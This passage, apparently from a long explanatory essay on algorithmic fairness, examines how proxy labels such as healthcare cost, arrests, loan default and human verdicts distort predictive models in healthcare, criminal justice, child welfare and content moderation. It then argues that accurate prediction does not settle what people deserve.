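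Total cost has some logic as a label for a programme meant partly to save money, but avoidable cost fits even that aim better, because such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on routine care. All three labels also depend on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra support, which a count of chronic conditions cannot test.

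Leaving the final decision to doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

### After the study

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the tool. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health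 care algorithms. The 84 percent figure comes from past records, so it doesn't measure how many more patients received support or whether their health improved.

*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) points out that removing racial bias from one measure of health does not guarantee that other measures are free of it. Chronic conditions, too, are recorded only if a doctor diagnoses them. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the true gap in health was even larger than the reported one.

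The programme itself may also change how well cost reflects need. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient can increase costs while improving health, so the patient would look needier in the cost data as their need fell. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed a synthetic version of the hospital data and found that the cost label's error rates for enrolled patients were very different from those for patients as a whole. Enrolment was not random, though, so the difference could also reflect which patients joined.

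### Why the same repair is harder for crime

A better label is harder to find for crime than for illness. The hospital had two kinds of evidence about the same patients, and most patients want their doctor to know they are ill. People who commit crimes usually want to hide them, and the common alternatives to arrest records come from the same police work. The table compares five possible labels for reoffending.

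| Candidate | What it measures | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | Police decisions to arrest, for offences of every kind | Offences police never detect; it also includes wrongful arrests | Low to collect, but it keeps unproven accusations in use |
| New arrest for violence | Police decisions to arrest for violent offences | Undetected violence and all non-violent crime | The same as for any arrest |
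| New conviction | Offences that a defendant admitted or a court found proven | Undetected offences and cases that prosecutors dropped | Lower, because it leaves out unproven accusations |
| Self-report | Offences that people admit to an interviewer | Offences that people hide or forget | High, because people reveal crimes nobody else may know about |
| Victim survey | Crimes that victims describe, whether or not they told the police | Murder, drug offences and usually the offender's identity | Falls on victims, who have to describe what happened to them |

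Researchers can use victim surveys to estimate how much crime the police miss in a group or area, but not to label individual defendants. A woman may tell an interviewer that a young man robbed her, but researchers cannot tell from her answer whether he was a defendant whom a judge had released the month before.

Self-reports can provide individual labels, but only if people trust that their answers will not be used against them, for example to raise their risk scores. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* suggests that developers who cannot afford to collect the true outcome for everyone should try to collect it for a smaller sample. For crime, researchers could confidentially interview some released defendants and compare their answers with arrest records.

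Even confidential survey answers can mislead. Suppose 400 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend and police arrest 100 of them, a detection rate of 25 percent. All 100 admit their offences because they know there is a record, but only half of the other 300 do. The survey then counts 250 reoffenders, which gives a detection rate of 40 percent. If one group is more candid than another, the difference in candour will look like a difference in policing.

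Better measures exist for a few offences. The same paper cites research by Cai and others, who estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. A comparable record of thefts or assaults would require far more intrusive surveillance.

For a court concerned with violence, a new arrest for violence is probably the most defensible of the five. It matches the court's concern better than an arrest for any offense, and unlike a conviction, it does not depend on a prosecutor's later decisions. But violent arrests are rarer, so a model has fewer cases to learn from, and detection still varies greatly from place to place. Surveys are more useful for estimating those differences than as labels.

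### Is loan default the event of interest?

Lending seems to avoid these difficulties. If a lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay a particular loan on particular terms, default is very close to the true outcome. The lender's own accounts show missed payments, so it does not have to search for them the way police search for crime.

Lenders often use default to judge creditworthiness, which is a broader quality. Guerdan and colleagues treat default as a proxy for it, and the two can differ because the lender's decision affects whether the borrower defaults. Suppose a borrower can afford $300 a month. He will repay a loan that costs $280 a month but default if a higher interest rate raises the payment to $320. If the lender charged the higher rate because it considered him risky, his default will appear to confirm that judgement. The lender's repayment records also cover only the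 applicants it accepted.

An accurate record of default can also reflect other people's discrimination. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a disabled borrower who has trouble repaying because employers refuse to hire people with disabilities. Equal opportunity, which compares borrowers who do repay, would not capture this. Kusner and Loftus propose using a causal model to estimate what repayment would have been without the discrimination. But the lender wants to know whether the borrower can repay, and that still depends on the borrower's actual income.

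The claim about default is right for a narrow prediction, but it does not extend to whether someone is generally reliable with money or whether a lender should refuse them.

### Testing a label with several proxies

Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers often run together. The first is a measurement model, a rule for estimating the true outcome from what the data contain:

estimated true outcome = F(inputs, past decisions, recorded outcomes).

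The second is a prediction model, which predicts that estimate from facts available at the time of a new decision. A developer who trains directly on rearrest has still chosen a measurement model, one which assumes that the outcome of interest (Y*) equals the recorded label (Y). Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that make this assumption. Checking accuracy on new cases tests only the prediction model.

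To find out what could go wrong in the first step, they draw a causal diagram, with arrows showing what affects what. The possible problems depend partly on whether the decision affects the outcome. A model's estimate of a food's nutritional content cannot change the food, so the only concern on their list is an inaccurate label. Decisions about bail, loans and medical care do change what happens next, so developers also have to consider missing labels, the effects of past decisions, which people those decisions favoured, and any unrecorded information that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

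One recommended check is outcome cross-validation, which is training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, as in the table of health labels. A child welfare agency could train a model on later placement in foster care, then check whether high scores also predict children's admission to hospital. Hospital admissions are a useful check because the agency doesn't decide who is admitted, whereas it may influence who enters foster care.

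Latent-variable models combine several imperfect measures to estimate something that none of them records directly. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* proposes this for health, with cost and chronic conditions among the measures. Latent class analysis is the version for outcomes that are categories. It usually assumes that, among cases with the same true outcome, the measures' errors are unrelated.

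A simplified calculation shows how such methods can reveal missing cases. Suppose police records identify 100 offenders, a survey identifies 200, and 50 people appear in both. The survey found half of the people whom police arrested. If it was equally likely to find the offenders police missed, it found half of all offenders, so there must be 400. In general,

estimated total = (number in first source × number in second source) / number in both.

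Suppose we use convictions instead of the survey, and courts convict 60 people, all among the 100 whom police arrested. The formula gives (100 × 60) / 60 = 100 offenders, which would mean police missed nobody. This estimate is wrong because convictions depend on arrests. Health measures can share errors too. If cost and diagnoses both depend on access to doctors, a model that combines them may partly measure access.

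### Testing what a score predicts

A label can also include something its users did not want to measure. For example, the British Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracies in benefit claims as its label for fraud, so honest mistakes counted as fraud. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites this case and proposes a statistical test for such problems. The test checks whether a score predicts an acceptable proxy, such as grades, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. It does not require the true outcome.

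The procedure first uses a separate set of cases to convert the score into a probability for each outcome. It then measures each person's prediction error for each outcome and tests whether the errors are larger for the unacceptable one. With several acceptable proxies, it ranks the errors within each person and compares the average rank with what random shuffling would produce. A score passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the unacceptable one. A failed test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

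Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but failed when it was race. For 91 percent of applicants, it predicted race with less error than any other outcome. A second model, trained to hide information about race, failed too.

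These failures are less informative than they look, because differences in how common the outcomes are still distort the comparison. Converting the score separately for each outcome is meant to prevent this but doesn't. In the law school data, 93 percent of people were White. A score with no information about race would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being White, and its average squared error would be 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065. For grades split at the median, an uninformative score has an error of 0.25. A model would therefore have to predict grades almost perfectly before its error for grades fell below its error for race.

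A measure that does not depend on how common an outcome is gives better evidence against the first model. Given one White and one non-White applicant, the model gave the White applicant the higher score 89 percent of the time. Given one applicant with high first-year grades and one with low grades, it ranked them correctly only 63 percent of the time. By contrast, the second model's scores correlated less with race than with any of the three measures of success, so the flaw in the test may be the only reason it failed.

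COMPAS also failed when Coston tested whether its scores predicted rearrest better than they predicted being under 25 or being Black. The age result has the same weakness as the law school result, because being under 25 was much less common than rearrest. The comparison with race is fairer because being Black and being rearrested were closer to equally common, and COMPAS failed it only narrowly. The p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if the score predicted race at least as well as rearrest, was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025.

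Passing the test would not have validated rearrest as a label because, as Coston acknowledges, a score can predict rearrest better than it predicts race even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these checks from providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems used in policing, credit and public benefits. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, so a developer who uses arrests to represent offending would have to say so. Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

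These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields that the Act lists, such as policing and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

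The Act does not specify how to look for bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes several measures that developers could calculate from their own data. Its measure for label bias compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, because errors in one group's labels should make its cases harder to separate. The measure can reveal random errors but may miss systematic ones. For example, if police arrest every offender on one street and none on the next, a model given the street as an input can predict the arrests very well.

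Experiments in the same paper also suggest that representative data are not enough. Removing 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's cases from the training data significantly widened the gap in true positive rates in one of eight comparisons. Changing 20 percent of that group's positive labels to negative significantly widened it in four of the eight. A provider could therefore collect data on every group in the right proportions and still train its system on labels that understate one group's needs or merits.

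## When the label is itself a human judgement

Some labels record a verdict rather than an event, such as a court's conviction of a defendant, a judge's order to remove a child from home, a moderator's decision to delete a post, or a paid labeller's decision that a photo breaks a dress code. An arrest label stands for what someone did, but a verdict is already somebody's attempt at the deserved outcome, D. The person who reaches it can be wrong about the facts, the standard, or both.

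### What would count as an error

| Verdict | What is true whatever the decision-maker thinks | How the verdict could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A court convicts a man of stealing a coat | Whether he took it and meant to keep it | He did not take it |
| A judge orders a child's removal from home | What has happened to the child so far | The judge misjudges the danger, or requires too much or too little of it before ordering a removal |
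| A moderator deletes a post as hate speech | What the post says and who wrote it | The moderator misreads the post or misapplies the platform's policy |
| A labeller decides that a dog is too large for a building | The dog's height and weight | The labeller misjudges the dog's size, or means something different by "large" than the building's owner does |

As with Ellis earlier, whether the man took the coat does not depend on the verdict. The other three verdicts depend more on a standard, such as how much danger justifies a removal. Two people who agree on a dog's weight can still disagree about whether it is large. If the owner sets a limit of 20 kilograms, a labeller who passes a 25-kilogram dog is wrong. Without a limit, there may be no right answer for a medium-sized dog.

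### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Many rules seem to require only a factual check. If a forum bans obscene language, for example, a developer could pay people to mark the comments that contain it, then treat every marked comment as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this produces the same labels as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

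The researchers wrote four imaginary rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. Twenty people assessed every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if any of the three answers was yes. In the rule condition, different people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision.

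| Rule | Banned features | Extra violations in the factual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Apartment pets | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
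| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the two conditions in the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation. The conditions differed significantly on 3.5 percent of individual comments and 37.8 percent of individual meals. Among meals on which people in the factual condition often disagreed, the conditions differed significantly on 63 percent.

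Part of the gap could come from asking three questions instead of one. If the correct answer to all three is no, and someone wrongly answers yes to each 10 percent of the time, independently, there is a 27 percent chance of at least one yes. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because people in the factual condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 features when each was compared separately.

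In a third condition, people answered the factual questions after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from those in the rule condition, so context alone did not explain the difference. Further checks on part of the data found no significant effect from asking about compliance instead of violation, or from asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

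Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts people gave in the rule condition. For all four rules, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to call a permitted item a violation. For forum comments, the two models' predicted violation rates differed by 13.5 percent for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 percent for comments that mentioned women. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding at least half the data.

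### Which answer is right?

The models trained on factual labels were harsher than people applying the same rule, but this does not prove the models were too harsh. The test treated the verdicts from the rule condition as correct, which favoured models trained on verdicts of the same kind. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice for systems meant to reproduce human judgement. They leave open whether the correct way to judge is to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then justify it.

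They suggest that people gave close calls the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description does not. Consider a labeller who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a skirt counts as short. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should say yes whenever the chance is above 50 percent. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should say yes only above about 67 percent, so she lets the skirt pass.

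If this explanation is right, a label from the rule condition combines what the labeller saw with her view of how bad each mistake would be. A developer who preferred to collect factual labels and openly set a stricter threshold would not reproduce people's verdicts with one adjustment, because the gap between the conditions varied from rule to rule and item to item.

Courts do not usually require jurors to report their factual findings before reaching a verdict, and doing so may change the verdict. In an older study by Simon and Mahan, jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act, so considering the facts first does not always make people harsher. But leniency can also do harm. When a labeller gives a sugary school meal the benefit of the doubt, the cook benefits, but the children who eat it may be worse off. People may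 also be more lenient towards some groups than others. Such bias is unlikely to explain the gaps in the meal and pet data, but it could easily affect verdicts about people.

The size of the gap in real use is uncertain. The rules were imaginary, nobody faced a penalty, and the labellers were online workers in the United States and Canada. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature. An ordinary sample would contain more clear cases, so the gap would probably be smaller.

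### Copying screeners or predicting removals

An agency with records of past judgements can train a model to reproduce them or to predict what happened afterwards. Child protection agencies face this choice when they screen reports of neglect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which reports to investigate. An investigator then visits the home, and a court can order the child's removal if urgent safety concerns remain unresolved. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

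A report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls it the likelihood that the child will experience harm within two years. These are different outcomes, because a child can suffer harm that no investigator discovers, and a judge can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

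A model trained to predict screeners' decisions would have a label for every call, including those that nobody investigated, and could learn from concerns that never lead to a removal. But it would repeat the screeners' mistakes and inherit their bias, as Rambachan and Roth proved for police searches. A model that predicts removals can correct a screener who keeps dismissing dangerous cases, but its label is also a human judgement, made by a different official at a later stage.

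*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2021) proposes combining expert decisions with observed outcomes. The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimates where the experts agree. Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so the method checks whether a prediction draws on the decisions of many experts or depends mostly on one or two. It uses the experts' decision as the label where they seem to agree, and the observed outcome everywhere else.

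For example, screeners might almost always investigate a report that a toddler spends nights alone. If investigators usually respond by arranging childcare, the child stays at home and the removal label is 0. A model trained on removals would learn that such calls are low risk. The combined method would label these calls 1, because screeners agree that they need a response.

Screeners could, however, agree just as firmly about something false. They might treat an empty fridge as a sign of neglect when the family is simply poor, and the method would label those calls 1 as well. The two kinds of agreement look the same in the records. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated experts who all shared a bias, the method failed. Many older techniques for combining labels have the same problem. Li and colleagues point out that these techniques usually assume labellers' errors are random, which rules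 out a prejudice that most labellers share.

Evidence on the Allegheny tool shows why it matters which human decision is used as the label. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before its introduction, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation when the child was Black than when the child was White. Among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, the gap was 9 to 10 points. The tool narrowed the overall gap by about 3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool, but a comparison with reports that the county must always investigate gave similar results for removals.

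Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and White children. They defined these errors by later removals, so the finding depends on how sound those removal decisions were, just as an audit against arrests depends on how sound the arrests were.

Removal decisions may not be even-handed. Baron and others, cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that calls about Black children in Michigan were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that disparity, so most of it arose later. If Allegheny resembles Michigan, a model that predicts removals could learn more bias than one that copies screeners' decisions.

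### When labellers disagree

Developers who hire several people to label the same item usually keep the majority's answer. This works well when there is a right answer and the mistakes are independent. If each person gets 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 6 percent.

But carelessness is only one of the reasons labellers disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: faults in the labelling task, such as unclear instructions or poor work, ambiguity in the text, and differences in people's perspectives. A vote can outweigh a few careless answers, but it cannot settle an ambiguous sentence such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", an example from Chew and colleagues. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that voting can also fail when there is a right answer but the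 experts are outnumbered. If only one of three labellers knows that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, the other two may outvote her.

When labellers disagree about the norm itself, adding more of them can make the result look more certain without making it more correct. Suppose 70 percent of potential labellers consider a certain insult merely offensive and 30 percent consider it hateful. The majority of a randomly chosen panel will choose "offensive" 78 percent of the time if the panel has three members, and 92 percent of the time if it has 11. The larger panel measures the majority opinion more reliably, but its label does not record that 30 percent disagree.

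Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for disputes of this kind in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. They disagreed on almost half the posts. In 43 percent of 950 disputed posts from the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

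Labellers who disagreed about these posts had often highlighted the same words. In 58 percent of such pairs, the words that both people highlighted made up at least half of all the words that either had highlighted. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone can highlight the right word and still click the wrong label, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to rule out such mistakes. In the other 57 percent of disputed posts, at least one person saw nothing offensive, which is a wider disagreement than one over degrees of harm.

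A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80 percent of the undisputed posts but only 58 percent of the disputed ones. When three people split two to one on a post, one of them picked at random matches the majority only 67 percent of the time, so the second figure is less alarming than it looks. The model's overconfidence is more worrying. When it chose the wrong label for a post disputed between hateful and offensive, it gave that label an average probability of 71 percent. A model that learned each labeller's habits separately was less overconfident, averaging 50 percent, but matched the majority on even fewer disputed posts.

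When a majority vote decides the label, whose judgements are outvoted depends on whom the developers recruit. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, White, male perspective. But in the safety judgements that *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) analyses, women, White people and people with degrees were each the larger group. Most demographic groups there still considered some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe.

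A majority vote can still be a fair summary if someone with the authority to set the norm has already set it. If a platform's policy defines hate speech in detail, labellers only have to apply the definition, and they mostly disagree about how it fits a particular post. If the policy bans hate speech without defining it, the majority also decides what counts as hate speech, although nobody chose the labellers for that purpose.

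Some alternatives make that choice visible. *The Consensus Trap* describes jury learning, in which a developer specifies the make-up of an imaginary panel and the model predicts how its members would judge a post. The developer must decide, for instance, how many seats to give the group that the post insults. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the division between offensive and hateful with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5. A scale would preserve more of the disagreement, but a platform that must either delete a post or keep it would still need a cut-off.

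## Why an accurate prediction of conduct does not settle what a person deserves

Even if a label recorded exactly what each person did, no labels were missing, and a model predicted them without error, a court, hospital or employer would still have to decide how to treat each person. Critics argue that the model's accuracy alone could not show that the decision was right.

### The argument and its premises

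The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision about a person is right only if it gives that person what he or she is due.
2. Developers grade a model on how well it agrees with a recorded outcome.
3. Even a perfect record of conduct does not determine what people are due.
4. So a model's accuracy does not, by itself, show that decisions based on it are right.

The idea that justice means giving people their due is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished between what a person is due regardless of how others fare and what he is due only in comparison with them. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case. The judge would pass a test that compares groups, but would still wrong every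 prisoner who was entitled to release.

Someone who judges decisions only by their results could reject the first premise. Giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to the most socially active people instead of the oldest could have saved vastly more lives, according to a study cited in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025). A young man who goes out every night has done nothing to earn a vaccine, so if he should get one first, it is because that benefits others. The argument still holds if we replace "what he or she is due" with "what the right standard requires". Even a perfect record of who goes out most would not settle whether saving more lives matters more than protecting the frailest.

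The premise about grading holds for the models described so far, including those trained on past verdicts. But accuracy describes a set of predictions rather than any one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a prediction that people with a certain score have a 70 percent chance of reoffending is accurate if 7 in 10 of them reoffend, even if a particular defendant with that score does not.

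Most of the dispute is about whether a perfect record of conduct could determine what people deserve. We can test this by imagining cases in which the data contain no errors.

### A city that records every offence

In a hypothetical city, sensors detect every offence, so there is no label bias. Two women each steal $40 worth of food, one to feed her children and the other to resell it. Their records are the same. The city could also record income and hunger, but no sensor can measure how much a thief's hunger should reduce her penalty.

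If records contain every relevant fact, people with identical records plausibly must deserve identical treatment. But this requires only consistency and does not determine which treatment they deserve. A court that fined every hungry thief $20 and a court that jailed every hungry thief for a year would both be consistent.

Complete detection also makes existing penalties harsher. Suppose police used to catch 2 percent of speeding offences and the fine was $200. A driver who sped 50 times a year paid $200 on average. With the sensors, he pays $10,000. The record proves that he committed all 50 offences, but it cannot settle whether he deserves a penalty 50 times as large as before.

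### A predictor that is never wrong

Suppose a judge has a flawless predictor of future crime. It predicts that a man awaiting trial will punch a stranger in a bar if the judge releases him. Punishing him for the punch would mean punishing him for something he has not done and, if he stays in jail, will not do.

Detaining him to protect the stranger is easier to defend, but the prediction does not settle that either. Under the threshold rule described at the start, even if the prediction is certain, detention is worthwhile only if preventing the crime does at least as much good as detention does harm. The judge still has to decide whether preventing one punch justifies detaining him for several months. Banning him from bars might also prevent the punch, but a prediction of what he will do if released without conditions gives no information about whether a ban would work.

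Narayanan makes a similar point about COMPAS. If ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still have asked whether the state may lock someone up for a crime he has not yet committed. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, adds that people must be able to anticipate which facts officials will use to predict crime, and to act to avoid them. A predictor that relied on the street where the man grew up would fail this condition even if it never made a mistake.

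### An accurate record of breaking an unjust law

Suppose a town forbids members of one religion to be outdoors after dark. Cameras record every breach, and a model predicts the breaches perfectly. A man who breaks the curfew to visit his sick mother has broken the law, but he does not deserve punishment.

A penalty can be unjust even if a judge has a duty to impose it. Someone who thinks judges must apply the law as written could say that the man is due the legal penalty. On this view, if the law fixes that penalty, an accurate record comes close to settling what the judge should do.

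Few laws are as plainly unjust as this one. When a law is broadly just, as a ban on theft is, deciding what people deserve requires an accurate record of who broke it. A court that is wrong about who stole a coat will punish the wrong person. The argument shows only that the court needs a standard for what people deserve as well as the facts.

### Matching the standard to the decision

The right standard depends on what is at stake.

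| Decision | Standard | What the decision-maker needs to know | Labels that developers have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing an offender | Desert | What he did and how far he was to blame | Rearrest |
| Detaining a defendant before trial | Danger and liability | What serious harm he would do if released, whether a milder measure would prevent it, and whether his conduct justifies restraining him | Rearrest or a missed court date |
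| Giving a patient extra care | Need | How ill she is and what help she lacks | Cost of care |
| Hiring an applicant | Merit | How well she would do the job | Sales, client ratings or staying for a year |

Liability here means that someone's own conduct, such as threatening a witness, has weakened his claim to be left alone. Someone can be liable to restraint without deserving punishment. The reverse is also possible, since a man who killed his business partner 30 years ago may deserve a long sentence but pose no danger now.

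Courts sometimes use the same score for decisions that need different standards. Officials in many American states and localities use COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that such tools blur the difference between deciding whether someone is guilty and choosing a sentence.

Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, separate the prediction from the rule for acting on it. They describe four principles for distributing scarce goods: desert, need, equality and efficiency. One of their examples shows how the same prediction can support opposite rules. A university department predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. It could interview the 10 percent of job applicants with the highest predictions because it thinks they deserve the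 chance. It could also offer career support to the 10 percent of its own staff with the lowest predictions because they need it most.

The principle can also change which label is right. In this example, adapted from another of theirs, an agency has two places on a training course for three people.

| | Job prospects without the course | Gain from the course | Past effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | High |
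| Ben | 4 | 3 | High |
| Cleo | 1 | 4 | Low |

If the agency rewards effort, a form of desert, it chooses Ana and Ben. If it chooses by need, it picks Ana and Cleo, the two with the worst prospects. If it wants the largest total gain, the efficiency principle, it chooses Ben and Cleo. Equality could mean holding a lottery, which treats everyone equally and requires no label, or making final outcomes as equal as possible. The second version means choosing Ana and Cleo, which leaves the three with prospects of 4, 4 and 5.

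A perfect prediction of people's job prospects without the course would be enough only if the agency had already decided to select people by need. To select for efficiency, the agency would have to predict how much the course would improve each person's prospects, which requires evidence about similar people who did and did not take it. To select by what people deserve, it would need a record of their effort.

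Kuppler and colleagues do not say which principle an institution should choose, and one of their examples shows how easy it is to choose the wrong label. They suggest the probability of repayment as a measure of who deserves a loan, but it fits efficiency better than desert. They accept that desert can be limited to things for which people are responsible. A nurse who loses her job in a recession becomes less likely to repay, but she has done nothing to deserve a loan less.

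### Prevention and risk

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that preventive decisions were never meant to reflect what a person deserves. A health officer who quarantines a traveller does not blame her for being infectious. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) defends the use of risk predictions by appealing to the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that everyone's similar interests should count equally, rather than to desert.

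This reply is correct if "desert" means what someone merits for past conduct. But a preventive decision must still meet its own standard, and counting interests equally means counting those of the person in jail. Narayanan describes a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed that risk. Most people have never been in jail, so their answers may be unreliable. Still, the survey directly compares the harm of jail with the harm of crime, which a measure of accuracy cannot do.

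Others reply that risk is a legitimate reason for a longer or shorter sentence. Slobogin (2021) proposes a system in which desert sets a range of sentences and the offender's risk determines where in that range the sentence falls. If the range for a burglary is two to four years, a high-risk burglar could serve four years and a low-risk one two, but no prediction could justify six. Accuracy matters in such a system, since two years of a person's life can depend on it. Even so, an accurate prediction does not settle what the offender deserves, because the range has to come from a judgement about desert that no risk score can supply.

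### Disagreement about desert

A more practical reply is that anyone can count arrests, while people disagree about what a person deserves, and an agency can't put off its decisions until philosophers agree.

Disagreement about what people deserve makes sentencing algorithms hard to evaluate. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* (2025) argues that nobody can properly judge how well such an algorithm performs without an ethical theory of how to distribute punishment, and that philosophers have not developed one far enough. Counting arrests does not remove this difficulty, because an agency that ranks offenders by predicted arrests has chosen risk as the standard, whether or not anyone defended that choice.

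Officials usually choose a policy without first agreeing on their values. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators learn what they value by choosing between specific policies. Two officials might agree to release first-time shoplifters, one because jail is expensive and the other because it is too harsh. A model, by contrast, needs an explicit target before training begins, and the developers may pick whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where officials might want to save as many years of life as possible but also to consider whether a patient's own choices caused the organ failure. The move to algorithms gave priority to saving years of life, with little public debate.

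### Human judges face the same gap

Judges cannot observe what a person deserves either, and they are often inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* describes an argument by Chiao that courts should compare AI with what judges do now, rather than with an ideal that nobody has achieved. It responds that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. That goes slightly too far, because someone can see that ten years for shoplifting is worse than one year without knowing the perfect sentence, though they still need a standard of what is excessive.

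The best evidence for Chiao's side is a simulation by Kleinberg and others, which Narayanan cites. In the simulation, using predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The second result would be an improvement under almost any theory of justice, if the recorded outcomes are reliable enough. But about 58 of every 100 people judges now jail would still be in jail, and the simulation provides no evidence that those 58 should be there.

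Judges also have the advantage that they can change their minds when someone argues that the usual standard does not fit the case before them. A model keeps predicting the target its developers chose until someone replaces it.

### The case against predictive optimization

The argument about desert concerns systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then use the prediction to make a decision about that individual. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this predictive optimization in *Against Predictive Optimization*. For example, a college uses predictive optimization when it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. Applying a fixed test-score cut-off does not count, and neither does training a model to copy the college's admissions officers.

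To show what could go wrong, they imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. The state expects to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15 percent while licensing 10 percent more of them. But wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so teenagers from poor areas are more likely to fail. Families move to better neighbourhoods so their children will pass. Because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model on speeding violations instead, and it works less well than they promised. Teenagers who pass come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks.

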